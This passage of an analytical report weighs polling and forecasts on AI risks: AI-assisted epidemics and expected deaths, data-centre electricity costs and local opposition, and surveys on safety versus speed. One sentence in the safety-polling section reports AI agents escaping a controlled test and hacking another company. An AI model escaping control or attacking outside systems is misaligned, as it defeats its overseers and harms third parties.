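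Parry and colleagues surveyed a separate panel and used a broader definition, which included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage even if they killed fewer than 100,000 people. The 0.2% is therefore not a correction of the earlier study's 0.3%.

Before they saw the results, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Their answers were closer together in the follow-up, perhaps because they had learned something from the trial. But they had also seen each other's forecasts, and people sometimes move towards the group without good reason.

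Parry and colleagues also asked how new trial results would change the forecasters' estimates. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. The forecasters expected lower success rates, with a median prediction for the AI group of 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one. Because they were so far off about the written test, a 2026 trial would be more useful than another round of predictions.

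### How much safeguards could help

The experts in the earlier study were fairly optimistic about prevention. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. The safeguards would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

In that forecast, the experts assumed that companies would keep their most advanced models on their own computers, instead of publishing them for anyone to download, and would prevent users from getting round the safety rules. They also assumed that firms that make DNA to order would check their customers and their orders. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that the checks on DNA orders are increasingly inadequate as AI tools for biology improve. If the checks fail more often than the experts assumed, the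 reduction will be smaller than they forecast.

### Expected deaths

Polls and forecasts can rank dangers in opposite orders because a rare event can cause more harm on average than a common one. The usual way to compare events is to multiply the probability of each by the number of deaths it would cause, which gives the expected number of deaths.

Suppose criminals use AI to attack 100 hospitals a year, and delayed treatment kills two patients in each attack. The attacks would be widely reported and would kill 200 people a year. Suppose also that an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people has a 0.3% chance of happening in a given year. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 × 100,000, or 300 a year. By this measure the epidemic is worse than the hospital attacks, even though it wouldn't happen in most years.

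The ranking depends heavily on the probability, as the table shows. The last column uses 2.5 million deaths, the central estimate for such an epidemic in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025).

| Annual probability | Whose estimate | Expected deaths a year if 100,000 die | Expected deaths a year if 2.5 million die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | Lowest quarter of forecasters, at most | 5 | 125 |
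| 0.2% | Median forecaster after the trial | 200 | 5,000 |
| 0.3% | Median expert, 2025 study | 300 | 7,500 |
| 0.4% | Median expert, powerful AI with safeguards | 400 | 10,000 |
| 1% | Highest quarter of forecasters, at least | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 1.5% | Median expert, if AI matches top virologists | 1,500 | 37,500 |

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is as bad as the hypothetical hospital attacks if its probability is 0.2%, which was the median forecast after the trial. The hospital attacks are 40 times worse if that probability is 0.005%, and the epidemic is five times worse if it is 1%. Two well-informed people can therefore accept the same calculation but disagree about which danger deserves more attention, because they estimate different probabilities.

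Most of these estimates cover every human-caused epidemic, including ones that have nothing to do with AI. For decisions about AI, the relevant number is the risk that AI adds. In the 2025 study, AI raises the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, or 1.2 percentage points, which gives 1,200 additional expected deaths a year if such an epidemic kills 100,000 people. The study counts only epidemics that kill at least that many, so the average death toll would be higher.

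In a more detailed calculation for attacks by individuals or very small groups, Righetti assumed that future AI systems become able to coach people with science degrees through such an attack, and that nobody takes extra precautions. The annual chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These death figures are lower than the probabilities multiplied by 2.5 million because they are the middle results of many simulations in which all the estimates varied.

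The central figure of 14,000 has a range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work reached a central figure of 8,000, with a similarly wide range. Their agreement is reassuring, but they started from Righetti's model, and the field is small. Righetti also co-wrote both the laboratory trial and the 2025 forecasting study, so the three works are less independent than they may look.

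Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety rules. At the same value per death, the total would range from about $10 billion to $2.5 trillion. The rough estimate for all the layoffs that companies had attributed to AI over three and a half years is $12.5 billion, near the bottom of that range. Biological misuse would probably do more harm than those layoffs if AI reached the level Righetti describes. But the layoffs have already happened, while the epidemic depends on a chain of assumptions about future technology and the people who might abuse it.

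### When the worst case dominates

The choice of average also affects the combined forecast. If three forecasters put the risk at 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, their median is 0.3% but their mean is 0.435%. One very high forecast can raise the mean a great deal without changing the median. The median therefore limits the influence of an eccentric forecaster, but it also ignores how high the highest forecasts are, which is a drawback if they turn out to be right.

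The problem becomes extreme when the calculation includes human extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts of pandemics caused by genetically engineered pathogens, whether or not AI is involved. For a dangerous future period, superforecasters' estimates imply that such pandemics would kill an average of 0.0041% of the population a year, while experts' estimates imply 0.0460%. In a world of eight billion people, that is about 330,000 deaths a year by the superforecasters' estimates and 3.7 million by the experts'.

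Half of the experts' total for expected deaths comes from the possibility of a pandemic that kills everyone. They put the annual chance of this at 0.0228%, or about one in 4,400, while the superforecasters put it at 0.0002%. Nobody can check whether the chance is one in 4,400 or one in 400,000, yet using the lower figure would remove nearly half of the expected deaths. Expected harm is still useful for showing which assumption the disagreement depends on, but it can't settle who is right.

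The deaths would also be spread unevenly over time. A society with 1,500 expected deaths a year from epidemics would have none in most years. At 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one epidemic in a decade is 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%, and at 0.2% it is about 2%. People can judge the danger of job losses from their own experience much sooner, but they would probably see no epidemic for ten years and conclude that the experts had exaggerated, even if the higher forecast were correct.

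### Counting the lives AI might save

The calculations so far include only harm, but Seismic's respondents had to weigh harm against benefit, so their optimism could be justified even if AI does make attacks more likely.

If natural epidemics kill an average of 200,000 people a year over the long run, mostly in a few terrible years, AI could save 2,000 lives a year by preventing 1% of those deaths through earlier warnings and better vaccines. That would more than offset the 1,200 additional deaths calculated from the 2025 forecasts. AI would have to prevent 6% to offset Righetti's 12,000. Those percentages don't seem impossible, but nobody has measured how many deaths AI will prevent, and the forecasts of attacks are not much more certain.

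Even if AI's benefits outweighed the harm from attacks, that wouldn't be a reason to accept the attacks, because most of the benefits don't depend on giving dangerous help to everyone. A company can let a vaccine laboratory use its best model and refuse the same help to an anonymous user. But a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses can also block people trying to cure the diseases those viruses cause.

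## Electricity bills and data centres

Higher electricity bills do far less harm than an epidemic would, but people pay them every month. In RealClearPolling's February 2026 account of the Politico poll, electricity costs (29%) and blackouts (24%) both outranked job loss (21%). The original poll asked a narrower question, so these figures do not establish that the burden of data centres is among the public's leading worries about AI.

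### What the Politico poll asked

Politico and its polling partner, the London firm Public First, surveyed 2,093 US adults online from January 16 to 19, with a margin of error of two points. Plautz and Marshall (2026) present the figures in *What do people know about data centers?* as answers about the main drawback of building data centres in the United States. Respondents were not naming their biggest worry about AI, so someone most worried about engineered viruses could still have chosen electricity prices.

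Politico's articles list six of the drawbacks: electricity prices, blackouts, the cost to taxpayers, job losses, noise and environmental damage. None of these is a form of misuse, so the poll is not evidence that people fear high bills more than hackers or bioweapons.

In Politico's *Data centers are a growing political issue* (2026), 23% of respondents chose the cost to taxpayers as a drawback. This and the other three figures add up to 97%, which would leave only 3% for noise, environmental damage and people who didn't know, so respondents could probably choose more than one drawback. If so, some will have chosen both electricity prices and blackouts, and adding those two figures overstates how many people worry about electricity.

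Among 18- to 24-year-olds, job losses came first, at 30%. Building a data centre creates jobs, so these respondents were presumably thinking of the work that AI might replace rather than the data centre itself.

### Electricity compared with the other worries

When pollsters ask about AI's effects on both jobs and energy, people express more concern about jobs. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, concern about permanent job losses was ten points higher than concern about AI's electricity use. The gap is wider in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers two surveys. In February and March 2026, 38% of 1,330 adults expected AI to have a negative impact on household utility costs over the next ten years. In June and July, 58% of 1,320 adults expected a negative impact on employment and jobs.

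Annenberg warns against treating answers from different surveys as a single ranking. But people's overall view of AI hardly changed between the two surveys, so timing is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between utility costs and jobs. Uncertainty explains part of it, since 26% weren't sure about utility costs and only 7% weren't sure about jobs. Among people who gave an answer, the gap narrows to 11 points, with 51% expecting a bad effect on utility costs and 62% on jobs. Adults under 30 were more likely to expect AI to have a bad effect on utility costs (53%) than those 65 and over (25%).

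In October 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled members of KnowledgePanel, which Ipsos recruits by random sampling. About two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) also reports that, among several risks from the growth of AI, respondents most often rated the hacking of secure computer systems as a high risk (73%), followed by the elimination of many jobs (65%).

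The hacking result supports the claim that the public ranks cyberattacks first, although "AI hacking" could cover an AI system acting on its own as well as criminals using one. The figure for data centres doesn't belong in the same ranking, because someone who thinks well of AI can still oppose a data centre over traffic.

Another frequently cited figure is that 72% of Americans are at least somewhat concerned about AI's effects on the environment. It comes from a September 2025 survey of 3,154 adults by AP-NORC (2025), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, with funding from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC). The question was how concerned people were about the environmental impacts of four industries, and it didn't mention bills. For AI, 41% were extremely or very concerned, compared with 29% each for cryptocurrencies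 and meat production and 23% for air travel. These results don't show how concern about AI's environmental impact compares with concern about its other dangers.

A year later, the figure had risen from 41% to 53%. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, attribute much of the increase to Democrats. When asked directly about data centres in the 2026 survey, 63% of respondents were very concerned about the effect on electricity prices, 57% about water supplies and 53% about power outages, according to EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026).

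### Opposition close to home

Opposition to local data centres has grown quickly. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) tracks US voters' views from March 2025, when about half would have supported a data centre in their area. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a single survey from March 2026, and BTW Media reports a July repeat of Politico's poll.

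| Pollster | Date | Location in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | March 2025 | Local area | 51% | 26% |
| Change Research | December 2025 | Local area | 36% | 52% |
| Politico | January 2026 | Within three miles of home | 37% | 28% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | "Your area" | 21% | 49% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | Local area | About 25% | 71% |
| Change Research | April 2026 | Local area | 25–26% | About 65% |
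| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | "Your area" | 14% | 61% |
| Politico | July 2026 | Within three miles of home | 24% | 41% |

Opposition rose in all three series, but its level depends heavily on the answer options. Around the turn of the year, Change Research and Politico found nearly the same support, but opposition was 52% in Change Research's poll and 28% in Politico's, where 36% said they neither supported nor opposed a data centre nearby. Many people without a firm view probably say "oppose" when a pollster pushes them to choose. Leaving out the 30% who took neither side in Annenberg's first survey raises opposition from 49% to 70%, almost the same as Gallup's figure.

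Many people who hold these opinions know little about data centres. Roughly a quarter of respondents to Politico's January poll didn't know what a data centre was or got its main function wrong. Some thought it was a place where the public could play virtual-reality games.

Data centres also came last when Politico's respondents chose up to three top issues facing the country. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December but far below the share who named the cost of living. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* asserts that opposition had a "huge impact" on the November midterm elections. The 57% figure can't establish this, because people can oppose a data centre without choosing a candidate on that basis.

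### What data centres have done to prices

Data centres account for roughly 4.4% of US electricity consumption, up from 1.9% in 2018, according to Fortune (2026). The 4.4% matches Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate for 2023, so the share is probably higher now, after three more years of construction. The laboratory projected a share of between 6.7% and 12% for 2028.

Plautz and Marshall cite federal data showing that electricity prices rose 6.7% in 2025, faster than inflation. That would add about $10 to a household's $150 monthly bill. Data centres can't be responsible for the whole increase, because utilities were also repairing old equipment and paying for damage from extreme weather. If data centres caused a quarter of it, they added about $2.50 a month. The true fraction isn't settled, and Brookings' *How rising electric rates could affect the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports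 that experts disagree about how to rank the causes.

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power lines and other fixed costs, and its customers use a billion kilowatt-hours. Each kilowatt-hour covers 10 cents of those costs. A new data centre then uses another 200 million kilowatt-hours. If serving it adds $10 million a year to the fixed costs, the amount per kilowatt-hour falls to about 9.2 cents. If it requires $40 million a year in new equipment, the amount rises to about 11.7 cents, unless the data centre pays the difference. In the 2026 EPIC survey, 73% of respondents wanted data centres to pay for grid upgrades.

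The effect of data centres on electricity prices varies by region. A report co-written by Matthew DeCourcey of the consulting firm Charles River Associates found no national price increase from data centres so far. Other evidence links them to higher prices on the PJM grid, which serves parts of the Midwest and the Mid-Atlantic. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale electricity costs had more than doubled in neighbourhoods with data centres. Wholesale costs are what utilities pay for power and make up only part of a household's bill, so bills will have risen by less. Bove writes that in most of the country, data centres have probably affected prices less than storm damage and utilities' own investments have.

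The main local benefit is work. Two-thirds of the people who told Gallup they favoured a local data centre gave economic reasons, and 55% mentioned jobs. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 319,000 extra construction jobs suggests they are right to expect work, but running a data centre takes far fewer people than building one. A town may therefore get good wages for two years and then live with the noise for decades, while any increase in electricity costs falls on customers across the region.

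### Why a small bill can outweigh a large danger

In January, 37% of Politico's respondents supported a data centre in their area. RealClearPolling reports that support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Support for a law against climate change also fell as the cost rose in the 2025 AP-NORC survey, which randomly assigned respondents a monthly cost. Support was 38% among those shown $1 and 24% among those shown $40.

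A cost that is sure to come can matter more to voters than a larger but improbable one. Suppose a data centre adds $10 a month to a household's bill, or $120 a year, and some AI-related disaster has a 1% chance each year of costing the same household $20,000. The disaster's average cost is $200 a year, which is more than the data centre adds. But over ten years the household will receive 120 higher bills, and there is a 90% chance that the disaster won't happen. A politician who prevents the disaster may get no credit, because voters won't know it would have happened.

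Residents can also oppose a data centre by going to a planning meeting and asking the council to refuse a permit. They have no similar way to stop a foreign government from attacking the power grid. By June 2026, local officials had proposed more than 120 moratoriums (temporary bans on construction) in 38 states, according to Bove. In the first three months of the year, opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres.

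Most opponents do not live next to a data centre. In a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, only 8% were sure they lived near one. Pew puts the share of Americans who live within five miles of one at 38%, so many people evidently have one nearby without knowing it. Politico found that 53% of people within a mile of a data centre would support another, compared with 31% of people at least 20 miles away. Those who live closest may have found that a data centre isn't so bad, or they may live in cities, where people are used to large buildings.

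In a poll of 1,463 voters from July 28 to August 1, 2026, Issues & Insights (2026) found that 75% were concerned that their household electricity bills would rise over the next year. The question did not mention data centres. Someone who already expects to pay more is likely to listen when a candidate blames someone for the increase, even if storms and old power lines did more to raise bills.

### Are people really objecting to AI?

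A different explanation is that people oppose data centres because they distrust AI and can't vote against AI itself. Miquel Vila, an analyst who tracks the protests for Data Center Watch, told Bove that opponents see stopping data centres as the way to stop AI. The Milltown report, as quoted by Redmond Channel Partner (2026), attributes opposition mainly to "broader concerns about AI, Big Tech, and economic fairness". If this is right, cheaper electricity would do little to reduce opposition, and polls on data centres partly measure fear of AI's other possible effects, including job losses.

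The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia tried to test the idea with a randomised experiment comparing attitudes to data centres with attitudes to warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but judge the AI industry as a whole when they evaluate a data centre. The institute believes US security depends on data centres. This doesn't make the experiment wrong, but the institute would be more comfortable finding that people dislike the industry than that they have looked at the buildings and found them harmful.

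Annenberg's surveys are the best evidence on the other side. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country stayed at around 40%. Growing distrust of AI therefore can't explain the increase. But people who already distrusted AI may have learned only that year that they could fight data centres.

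Heavy users of AI were much less likely than non-users to expect it to be bad for the country (29% against 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60% against 64%). This makes it less likely that opposition to data centres is mostly distrust of AI, because heavy users would then have been much less opposed.

Experiments with question wording give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Support for building data centres nationally was 35% when Change Research's question mentioned AI and 37% when it didn't, and the difference was minimal for local data centres. By then, however, many voters probably thought of AI whenever they heard "data centre", so mentioning it gave them no new information. Politico found a much larger drop when it described a push by President Trump to develop AI models by building data centres, with support among Kamala Harris's voters falling from 49%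 to 28%. Trump's name probably caused most of that drop, since mentioning AI made so little difference in Change Research's poll.

When Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About a fifth gave economic reasons, such as higher utility bills, and a similar share mentioned local quality of life. Most of the remaining answers were objections to AI itself. People don't always know or admit their real motives, but these answers suggest that AI is one objection among several.

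They also suggest that bills matter less than is implied by polls that give people a list of problems. Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, reports in *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* that voters picked utility costs as the more concerning issue in 64% of head-to-head comparisons with other problems caused by data centres. In Gallup's survey, though, 73% of people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy opposed a local data centre, compared with 65% of people who didn't, a gap of only eight points. The gap for worry about the environment was 26 points.

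In June 2026, the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked adults who didn't support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, enough to cover an extra $10 a month on electricity bills for 83 years. Another 22% wanted more than $1 million or refused any amount. People name high prices when they know nobody will pay them, so the real figure may be much lower, but the typical respondent seems to have wanted compensation for more than electricity.

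Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that AI companies can weaken support for statewide moratoriums on data centres by promising to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. These promises would do little to persuade someone who objects only to AI itself.

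## Safety or speed: polls that force a choice

People can tell a pollster that they worry about hackers, layoffs and electricity bills without giving anything up. Forced-choice questions pair safety with a drawback, usually slower progress or a smaller lead over other countries. Large majorities of Americans still choose safety, but most of them already want AI to slow down, so they may not see slower progress as a drawback.

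### Large majorities for safety

Ipsos polled 1,277 US adults online for Reuters over four days ending on September 20, 2026, with a margin of error of three points. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 73% thought it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to keep a lead over other countries, while 23% thought the opposite. In a Quinnipiac University Poll published ten days later, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

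Shortly before these polls, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, that an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the threat to humanity, and that major AI companies had called for slower development.

That news can't explain the majorities, because earlier polls found similar ones. *Americans to business* (Axios, 2025) describes a Harris poll in which people chose between getting AI right the first time and reaching breakthroughs sooner but making mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which registered voters chose between a careful approach and rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. In a Gallup survey described in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall), 80% would keep safety rules even if that slowed AI development.

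| Date of poll | What safety would cost | Chose safety | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Later breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| December 2025 | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| September 2026 (Ipsos) | Priority for a lead over other countries | 73% | 23% |
| September 2026 (Quinnipiac) | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |

The last two rows differ partly because the questions were structured differently. Quinnipiac asked whether people supported a single policy, which invites agreement. Ipsos made respondents pick the more important of two goals.

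The September news doesn't seem to have changed people's general view of AI much either. Reuters reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on that change is roughly four points, so the three-point rise could be chance.

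### The lead that few Americans see

More people value a lead over other countries than the 23% who put it first. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% considered it unimportant. If the Pew and Ipsos samples held similar views, about half of Americans care at least somewhat about leading but would still put safety first.

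The Ipsos question also implied that the United States has a lead. Pew found that only 12% of Americans thought their country was more advanced in AI than China, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% weren't sure. For someone who thinks China is ahead, "maintaining a lead" isn't a real option. A question about catching up could have produced a different result, but it is hard to know in which direction, because some people would find the race more urgent and others would decide it was already lost.

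Voters disagree much more about how the country should pursue safety than about whether to prioritise it. A Fox News (2026) poll from May 15 to 18 found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would prioritise protecting the public interest. But voters split almost evenly, by 51% to 49%, on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while the same share of Republicans wanted the country to act independently.

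A voter who chose safety over a lead in the Ipsos poll might have been thinking of a slowdown by the United States alone or of an agreement that also slowed China. The United States could fall behind if it slowed down alone, whereas an agreement could make AI safer without changing who was ahead.

### When slower progress is no sacrifice

Quinnipiac also asked what US companies should do about the pace of AI development and offered four options. Of the respondents, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down, so 77% preferred a slower pace. The same poll asked about safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but most respondents would have welcomed that slowdown.

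The small drop in support is evidence for the same conclusion. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% considered guardrails for AI important, and 86% supported independent standards that might slow development. Because the questions differ, the five-point gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the possible slowdown reduced support. But the gap would probably have been larger if many people had considered slower development a serious loss.

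Other polls from that month found fewer people who wanted a slower pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from September 24 to 28, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be bad, and about a third gave neither answer. Only the 8% in the AP-NORC survey and the 13% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll clearly saw a slower pace as bad, though the 27% who thought the pace was about right might have minded a little.

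People can want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to misuse. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who worries most about people losing their jobs, including himself. He imagines self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. If he chose safety over speed in a poll, he would also be choosing to keep his job longer.

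Many respondents may be in a similar position, since 71% of Americans told Pew in June that they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. So the majorities for safety are weak evidence that people care more about preventing cyberattacks or biological attacks than about their own livelihoods.

### Slow down or stop?

Support for a complete halt depends on whether the poll also offers a milder option. In its autumn 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until its safety was proven. A year later, when Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, 30% of respondents chose to stop.

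Many people who accept a pause would probably be satisfied with a slowdown. That is more likely than support for a halt having fallen by half in a year that brought more alarming news about AI. Nearly three-quarters of the Future of Life Institute's respondents also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both. The wording also differed, and proving a system safe could take much longer than evaluating it.

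CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, found, as Quinnipiac did, that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were also optimistic about AI's scientific advances and concerned about its effect on jobs. Someone with both views has a good reason to prefer a slowdown, since a halt would delay new medicines as well as layoffs.

### Misuse or rogue agents

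When Quinnipiac also made people choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would do harm, and 12% had no opinion. The 19-point lead is far too large to be chance in a normal national poll. The poll came soon after the news about OpenAI's agents, which should have raised concern about autonomous agents.

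This is some of the best evidence that the public worries more about misuse than about AI acting on its own. But the question didn't name cyberattacks or biological weapons, and respondents may have taken "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" to mean a terrorist, a government spying on its citizens or an executive replacing the whole staff with software. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so some may have pictured those leaders rather than criminals.

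Many people who chose human misuse must also have been worried about the danger from AI itself. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and the CBS poll found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative.

### What would people pay?

None of these polls has respondents choose between safety and their own income or job, or weigh the prevention of misuse directly against jobs, prices or economic growth. They show that people would give up some technological progress for safety, but not whether someone who fears a biological attack more than unemployment would accept a greater risk of losing work to prevent such an attack.

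The AP-NORC poll had people rate several of these goals separately. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important, but only about half did so for innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

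If 80% gave a high rating to human control and 80% to protecting workers, at least 60% must have rated both highly. Their answers to a forced choice between the two would be the most informative. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports a similar comparison from August, when 68% wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety and 61% to ensure economic stability. The seven-point lead for public safety also doesn't show which people would choose if they could have only one.

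Pollsters could propose a rule requiring safety tests for powerful AI models and find the cost at which most people stop supporting it. AP-NORC used a similar method in its 2025 climate survey, where support fell from 38% at $1 a month to 24% at $40.

Support for AI safety starts from a much higher level. If a monthly cost reduced Quinnipiac's 86% by the same 14 points, 72% would still support the standards. If it reduced support by the same proportion, a little over a third, support would fall to about 54%. Both are majorities, but the calculation is generous because the higher climate figure already included a $1 cost, while Quinnipiac's 86% included none.

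A question about jobs would be harder to write. Delaying a powerful AI model could save call-centre jobs but eliminate construction jobs, so respondents would disagree about whether safety rules create or destroy work. The question would have to specify the effect on jobs, for example by asking whether people would accept 100,000 fewer jobs next year if that halved the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic. People could still reject the premise, and most would not know how likely such an epidemic was, but they would have to give up something they want.

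### Likely extinction, low priority

Another way to test how deeply people care is to ask which issues matter most to them. The online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

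Believing that extinction is likely seems to make surprisingly little difference to people's priorities. If 27% thought extinction was likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI, about 2% did both, or around 7% of the believers. The other 4% who ranked AI made up about 5% of the 73% who didn't think extinction was likely. The published figures are rounded, so even this small difference may not be real.

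These voters may still care about extinction. With only two choices, a voter who can't afford a doctor may have to leave out something else that worries her a great deal. She may also expect extinction to come long after her lifetime, or think that no politician could prevent it. Other voters may have said extinction was likely just to express dislike of AI, without considering the probability. The poll can't distinguish between these groups, which would respond very differently to a candidate who promised to regulate AI.

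AI also ranked far below the cost of living in the autumn Gallup and Politico polls, but the questions differ too much to show whether AI had become more important to voters over the summer.

Voters who do care about AI also have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. AI is unlikely to decide many votes while so many people trust neither party to handle it.

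Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, after which opinion can change quickly. He compares it to ending the constitutional right to abortion, which was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it in 2022, though polls didn't show until then how much it would hurt Republicans. The Argument's evidence about AI is its finding that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which it describes as the two most exposed to AI.

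That pattern fits the explanation, but two industries are weak evidence. Factory workers were losing jobs to machines and foreign competition long before chatbots, so voters may want to protect manufacturing for older reasons. The abortion comparison is imperfect too, because the court's decision took effect on a known date and voters knew who was responsible. AI-related job losses could spread over many years, with employers, AI companies and politicians blaming one another. Jain says it is too early to know the political consequences.

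### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Some critics fear that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. In the experiments, described in SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

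Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential threats from AI made people more afraid of those threats but did not make them less worried about present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses. Participants remained much more worried about these than about existential threats.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the criticism, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry and directs it at whatever the latest headline describes. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage, which may differ from those of a few headlines in an online survey. They also don't test the people whose time is most limited, such as legislators. A legislator who holds a hearing on rogue AI has less time for one on biased hiring software, even if voters can worry about both.

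The contrast between present harms and future catastrophes also fits misuse poorly. AI-enabled cyberattacks already happen, but the worst ones may come later. Biological misuse is a future catastrophe, but people would be responsible for it rather than an AI system acting on its own. The finding that people worry more about present problems than about existential threats therefore doesn't show where they would rank cyberattacks or biological misuse.

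### The case for talking about everyday harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should spend less effort on extinction and more on jobs and children. They say that most people favour strong rules for AI but rank AI below other problems, and that officials and lobbyists largely decide policy on issues the public doesn't care much about. Campaigners would therefore have to make AI matter more to voters to get rules that reduce catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings are a poor way to do this because people avoid reminders of death and because they underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid progress in AI seem less urgent.

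They support this with data on internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite several well-publicised expert warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that a personal tragedy can interest people in regulation when an abstract warning can't. But this is only one news event, and people search out of curiosity, which may have little to do with how they would vote.

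Their main evidence is the October 2025 message test, in which messages about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst. Each respondent answered 15 questions, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times, enough to make chance a minor problem for any single message. The bigger problem is that only three messages represented each theme, so one badly written message could make a whole subject look unpersuasive. In the mental health theme, a line about an AI therapist did badly enough to pull down the average. People chose the other two messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. Extinction came last or second to last in most demographic groups, so its low rank probably isn't due to poor wording. The order of the themes in the middle, including weapons, is less certain.

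The test also didn't measure mobilisation, because respondents only picked messages in a survey and didn't have to sign a petition or call a politician. People in the focus groups saw retraining as their own responsibility, which gives some reason to doubt that respondents would have acted over jobs. A stronger test would send different messages to random halves of a mailing list and count how many people in each half acted.

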